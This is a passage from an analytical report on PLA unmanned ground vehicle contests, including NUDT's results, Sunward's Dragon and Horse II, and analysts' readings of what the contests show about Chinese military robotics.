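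NUDT gives few details about its rivals, so it is hard to judge how impressive the titles are. The totals of more than 30 and more than 40 teams cover every event, and NUDT doesn't give the smaller number that competed on the ground. The report on the seventh contest describes the teams as coming from universities around the world. For a sister event at the ninth contest, the Military Technical College invited undergraduate engineering teams from across Egypt. If the ground event draws similar students, NUDT mostly competed against undergraduates rather than against Norinco or the other Chinese military universities it met at home.

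The course is also much easier than the ground a PLA field vehicle has to cross. A small robot moving at 5 km/h, with the same half-second delay and braking as the vehicle in the earlier ditch example, can stop in less than 1 m. On a football ground, a sensor with a very short range may be enough, and a robot that cannot interpret its surroundings can stop without blocking a convoy or becoming a target. The published tasks do not require the robot to cope with jamming, carry a soldier's load for hours or keep working after days of dust and vibration.

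The ninth contest was scheduled for 26 to 31 July 2025, according to the Military Technical College's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Challenge*. Three searches found no NUDT result for 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the university entered again or kept its ground title.

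## What the contests changed and how analysts read them

### From a contest to equipment

An army can benefit from a contest even if it never buys the winning robot. When the Army Equipment Department publishes tasks, universities and companies learn what it wants before it writes any contract. The department can compare rival machines on the same ground without relying on the makers' own tests. A contest may also bring in new suppliers, give engineers practice and help officials decide which research to fund.

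The tasks are the easiest part to document. CSET summarises a notice from 2023 or 2024 for an unmanned-systems contest on behalf of an Army unit, in which teams had to find targets over a wide area, combine information into one picture and cross complex ground. A little evidence suggests that entrants respond to such requirements. In 2016, Zhou's team chose its positioning methods to meet the event's demands. But few teams have published anything similar, and some would have worked on the same problems anyway.

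Outsiders can't see the scores, so only the Army can use the comparisons, which may also be less reliable than they look. If one robot completes a course 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each gets a single run, there is a 32 percent chance that only the better robot finishes, a 12 percent chance that only the worse one does, and a 56 percent chance that both finish or both fail. Judges can separate them by time or by other tasks, but one contest is still a small sample for choosing equipment.

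Contests almost certainly give engineers useful experience, because a team has to make its sensors, software and vehicle work together by a fixed date. Clay writes in The Diplomat that the Army contest is often followed by a high-level meeting at which military units, universities and arms companies exchange information. Clay also suggests tracking where the winners of a Rocket Force contest later worked, but no such study of Crossing Obstacles has turned up.

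Some organisers have made substantial promises about funding. The Air Force said it would give winning technologies from its drone-swarm contest priority in its early-stage equipment research. According to CSET, the organisers of the 2025 contest with the drone landings went further, promising to develop promising technologies during the 2026–2030 five-year plan and to give advanced equipment priority in fast-track buying. CSET's summary of the 2023 notice for Crossing Obstacles mentions no such reward.

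A promise that the military kept is much harder to find. The best candidate is a swarm of fixed-wing drones from the state electronics company CETC. In October 2020 the social media account of the Air Force's swarm contest called it China's first operational drone swarm and posted a video of a flight test. Clay thinks at least part of the system may have come out of the contest, but wants more official information before drawing a firm conclusion. CETC's electronics academy helped manage the contest and built the swarm, so it may well have been developing the drones anyway.

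### Dragon and Horse II

The best-documented ground robot is Dragon and Horse II, an eight-wheeled carrier for troops and cargo made by Sunward, a construction-equipment company in Changsha, NUDT's home city. Sunward was one of the named champions of the 2016 contest. Its annual report for 2018, *2018 年年度报告* (2019), describes Dragon and Horse II as having defended the title that year, which suggests that the company won the same kind of event twice.

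The vehicle appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, about six weeks after the contest. Army Recognition (2018) reported from the show that the vehicle had won the contest's prize for high-mobility vehicles. It is about 5 m long, carries up to a tonne and can travel 100 km off-road. It can climb a 1.2 m step, cross a 1.8 m trench and turn on the spot.

In its *2020 年年度报告* (2021), Sunward says that it next won a contract for the Chinese military's first batch of unmanned equipment, beating the country's leading arms makers in the tender. It does not name the vehicle, and secrecy rules exempt it from giving details of its non-civilian business. The contract had no obvious effect on that year's sales, as Sunward's revenue from special equipment and other machinery fell by 40 percent in 2020, to 419 million yuan. However, this category mixes military and civilian products, and deliveries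 may have come later.

State television then broadcast footage, on a 4 January, of soldiers using what appears to be Dragon and Horse II. The defence journalist Dominguez describes soldiers loading the vehicle with ammunition crates and the vehicle leaving a landing craft alongside troops. Dominguez notes that the footage does not establish whether the vehicle had formally entered service. Army Recognition, apparently describing the same video, reports that it had. Dominguez's reading is safer, because armies also use equipment in exercises while they are still testing it.

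Neither account gives the year of the broadcast. It can't be earlier than 2019, since both refer to the 2018 air show, but it could have aired before or after the tender. The footage may show a trial that helped Sunward win the contract, or a vehicle that the Army had already bought. Or the contract may have been for a different machine.

If the Army adopted the vehicle, the contest probably helped. The contest's sponsor also buys the Army's equipment, so its officials had a chance to see the vehicle do the kind of work they wanted. Sunward was an outsider compared with Norinco, and two wins would have made it easier to take seriously.

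But Sunward was already doing military work well before the 2018 prize. Sunward (2017) listed military engineering machinery among the company's products in April 2017, six months after the 2016 final, when the company planned to put 90 million yuan into a subsidiary to manage its military businesses. It said it needed to organise a growing number of subsidiaries and did not mention the contest. It planned to put the same amount into an aviation subsidiary, so the military investment is poor evidence that winning in 2016 changed its strategy. Its annual report for 2018 also lists licences to develop and produce weapons.

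The tender was a separate competition, and Sunward might have won it without the prize. A tender document that gave credit for contest results, or an official's account of how the Army chose the vehicle, would be much better evidence. Without either, we can say only that the prize came first and probably improved Sunward's chances.

The case also provides little evidence about autonomy. The prize was for mobility, and the accounts of the vehicle describe its wheels, engine and load but not its sensors or software. Good mobility can make some autonomy unnecessary. At low speed, a vehicle that crosses a 1.8 m trench could drive straight over the 1 m ditch in the earlier example.

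No account of the contests or exercises describes an NUDT vehicle following a similar path, but no specific search was made for one. As a university, NUDT is also less likely than Sunward to leave such a record, because it does not mass-produce vehicles and Desert Wolf used an existing military chassis. If the Army adopted NUDT's work, it would probably be as software in another organisation's vehicle, and the manufacturer would have little reason to publicise the software's origin.

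### What analysts read into the contests

Clay argues that the change of attitude behind the contests matters more than the machines on display. In Clay's view, the PLA's equipment departments have begun to look beyond their usual suppliers and deal directly with younger engineers. Clay also expects a more open culture to help the military recruit graduates, and thinks American strategists should take the effort seriously.

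Sunward's success against the big arms makers fits Clay's argument fairly well. But an attitude is hard to measure, and an organisation can hold lively contests while still buying from the same companies. One way to test the argument would be to count how many entrants won their first military contract after a contest, and see whether that number rose. Sunward would not count, because it already had military business.

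CSET's study of 14 contests from 2023 and 2024 treats the announcements as signals of what the PLA wants and where it is weak. Its main findings are that the PLA wants forces in different domains, such as air and sea, to work together, that it is very interested in drones and in ways to stop them, and that it is drawing more universities and companies into military research.

The weaknesses that organisers describe are perhaps the most informative part of the contest material. The organisers of one 2023 contest complained that China's defences against drone swarms had little autonomy, handled multiple targets badly and responded slowly. Military organisations have good reason to hide such problems, so this complaint is more believable than a boast would be. The organisers may still have exaggerated somewhat, since they needed a problem to justify the contest.

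The finding about domains is weaker evidence of interest in joint work than it first appears. CSET counts 10 of the 14 contests as spanning at least two domains, but at least four of these were algorithm contests that qualify only because "cyberspace" is one of the labels. For example, the Air Force's simulated dogfights count as "cyberspace and information", and a contest to recognise ships from sonar and other signals counts as "sea" and "cyberspace". Neither required an air force and a navy to work together. The 2025 contest, in which drones landed on ground vehicles, is much better evidence.

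CSET acknowledges that its documents are a small fraction of the military procurement documents from those years. It found them mainly by searching for words such as "challenge" and "competition". This is a reasonable way to find contests, but it doesn't measure how important they are compared with ordinary contracts. CSET labels only one of the 14 contests, Crossing Obstacles, as purely a land contest. The study's conclusions therefore come mostly from contests for drones and algorithms, and may not apply equally to ground robots.

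A third reading appears in *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility*, a 2018 blog post whose text probably comes from the defence publisher Janes. The post interprets that year's contest as a sign that Chinese investment was moving towards autonomy and mobility. The prize for Dragon and Horse II supports the claim about mobility, but the evidence for autonomy is mainly the list of tasks. One contest is also weak evidence of a trend in investment, although the plans for later contests point the same way.

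### Reasons for caution

All three readings rely heavily on what the PLA and its suppliers choose to publish, and they have more reason to publicize successes than failures. A robot that fails half of its attempts still has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four, so a film crew that records several attempts will probably capture a success. Published failure rates would correct for this, but no account of Crossing Obstacles gives any.

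Contest ground is also easier to prepare for than a battlefield. The 2018 contest took place at a test site of the Army's armoured-forces institute, according to The Diplomat. Such a site may have very difficult slopes and ditches, but the organisers know where they are and can keep the course within what vehicles can survive. The robots are not under fire, and teams can repair them between runs.

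Chinese defence experts have also expressed doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some experts thought that complex and changing ground was still a serious problem for sensors. Others worried about the radio links used for remote driving, which can be jammed and have trouble carrying large amounts of video.

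Several authors doubted the data from exercises because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system that learns from them may behave differently in a war. The same criticism applies to contests, where teams learn what works on a particular course under particular rules. The authors also complained about the lack of common standards for testing military AI, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Contests partly address the lack of standards, because the entrants in a class at least face the same test, but they don't make it possible to test a weapon in every situation.

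NUDT is the most common author affiliation in these articles, with 14 in Bresnick's count. The university, which won in 2014, is thus also a major source of the literature on what can go wrong, although its researchers' articles may not all be pessimistic.

There are reasons to treat these doubts with caution. Bresnick sensibly counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because Chinese authors may not feel free to criticise the PLA openly. But an engineer may recommend better sensors even when the present ones are good, especially when seeking funding to develop them. Many of the authors also had no access to secret work. Most importantly, the articles are now at least four years old and AI has improved enormously since then, so although they are good evidence of what worried Chinese experts in 2022, they are poor evidence of what a PLA robot can do in 2026.

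### Ground robots in the PLA today

Ground robots have appeared in PLA exercises since at least 2019. Citing state television, Rovery reports in *Chinese armoured units conducts high-altitude drills with unmanned systems* that tanks trained with unmanned systems on the Qinghai-Tibet plateau in August of that year, at altitudes of up to 4,200 m. In 2022, a ten-day exercise that served as a final exam for officer cadets included unmanned reconnaissance and anti-tank vehicles, according to the Global Times (2022). By then, future officers were evidently expected to know how to work with such machines.

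More recent footage shows more weapons. Army Recognition describes a 2026 broadcast in which the ZRY222, a rocket-armed robot, moves with infantry and gives them fire support. In August 2026, China Military Online, the PLA's news site, posted *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), a video of Army troops training with robot dogs and drones. The caption doesn't describe what the robots did autonomously.

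Many of these machines still depend on people. Operators control the ZRY222 from a nearby vehicle. The VU-T10, a tracked Norinco vehicle of about 12 tonnes with a 30 mm cannon, comes with a remote control station, according to Mandal in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*. Norinco released footage of it firing but did not disclose the trial's results. A control station doesn't rule out autonomous driving, since an army may want a robot to drive itself but have a person decide whether to shoot. But none of this footage is good evidence that the robots can cross difficult ground alone.

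The armed four-legged "wolves" in a landing exercise in October 2025 may have been somewhat more independent. FDD (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls them semi-autonomous and says they probably carried several lidars. Army Recognition (2025) describes footage of what seems to be the same exercise and notes rapid progress but also problems with control, supply and survival under fire. Legged robots are vulnerable on a beach because they have little armour and may have no cover.

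The most confident recent assessment is *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers who examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. They acknowledge that state media may oversell unmanned vehicles but conclude that the PLA "is delivering". The requests include software to drive unmanned combat vehicles and hardware and software for robot dogs, often with short deadlines.

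Procurement requests are better evidence than contest notices because the military intends to pay for what it requests. But they still show what it wants, not what it already has, and the article's example of delivery is a drone swarm that the PLA "is developing". The researchers also warn that deploying such systems in a real war is much harder than building them. It seems safe to conclude that the PLA is spending seriously on ground robots, but not that it has many that work well without an operator.

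No source found so far links these newer robots to a result in Crossing Obstacles. The closest connection is Norinco, which entered a four-legged robot in 2016 and now makes one called Machine Wolf. The company may well have used what it learned at the contest, but it also had almost a decade to learn from other sources. The procurement requests show that the PLA can also ask manufacturers for robot dogs directly, and China subsidises technology companies that adapt civilian products for military use. A robot can therefore reach an exercise even if its maker never entered a contest.
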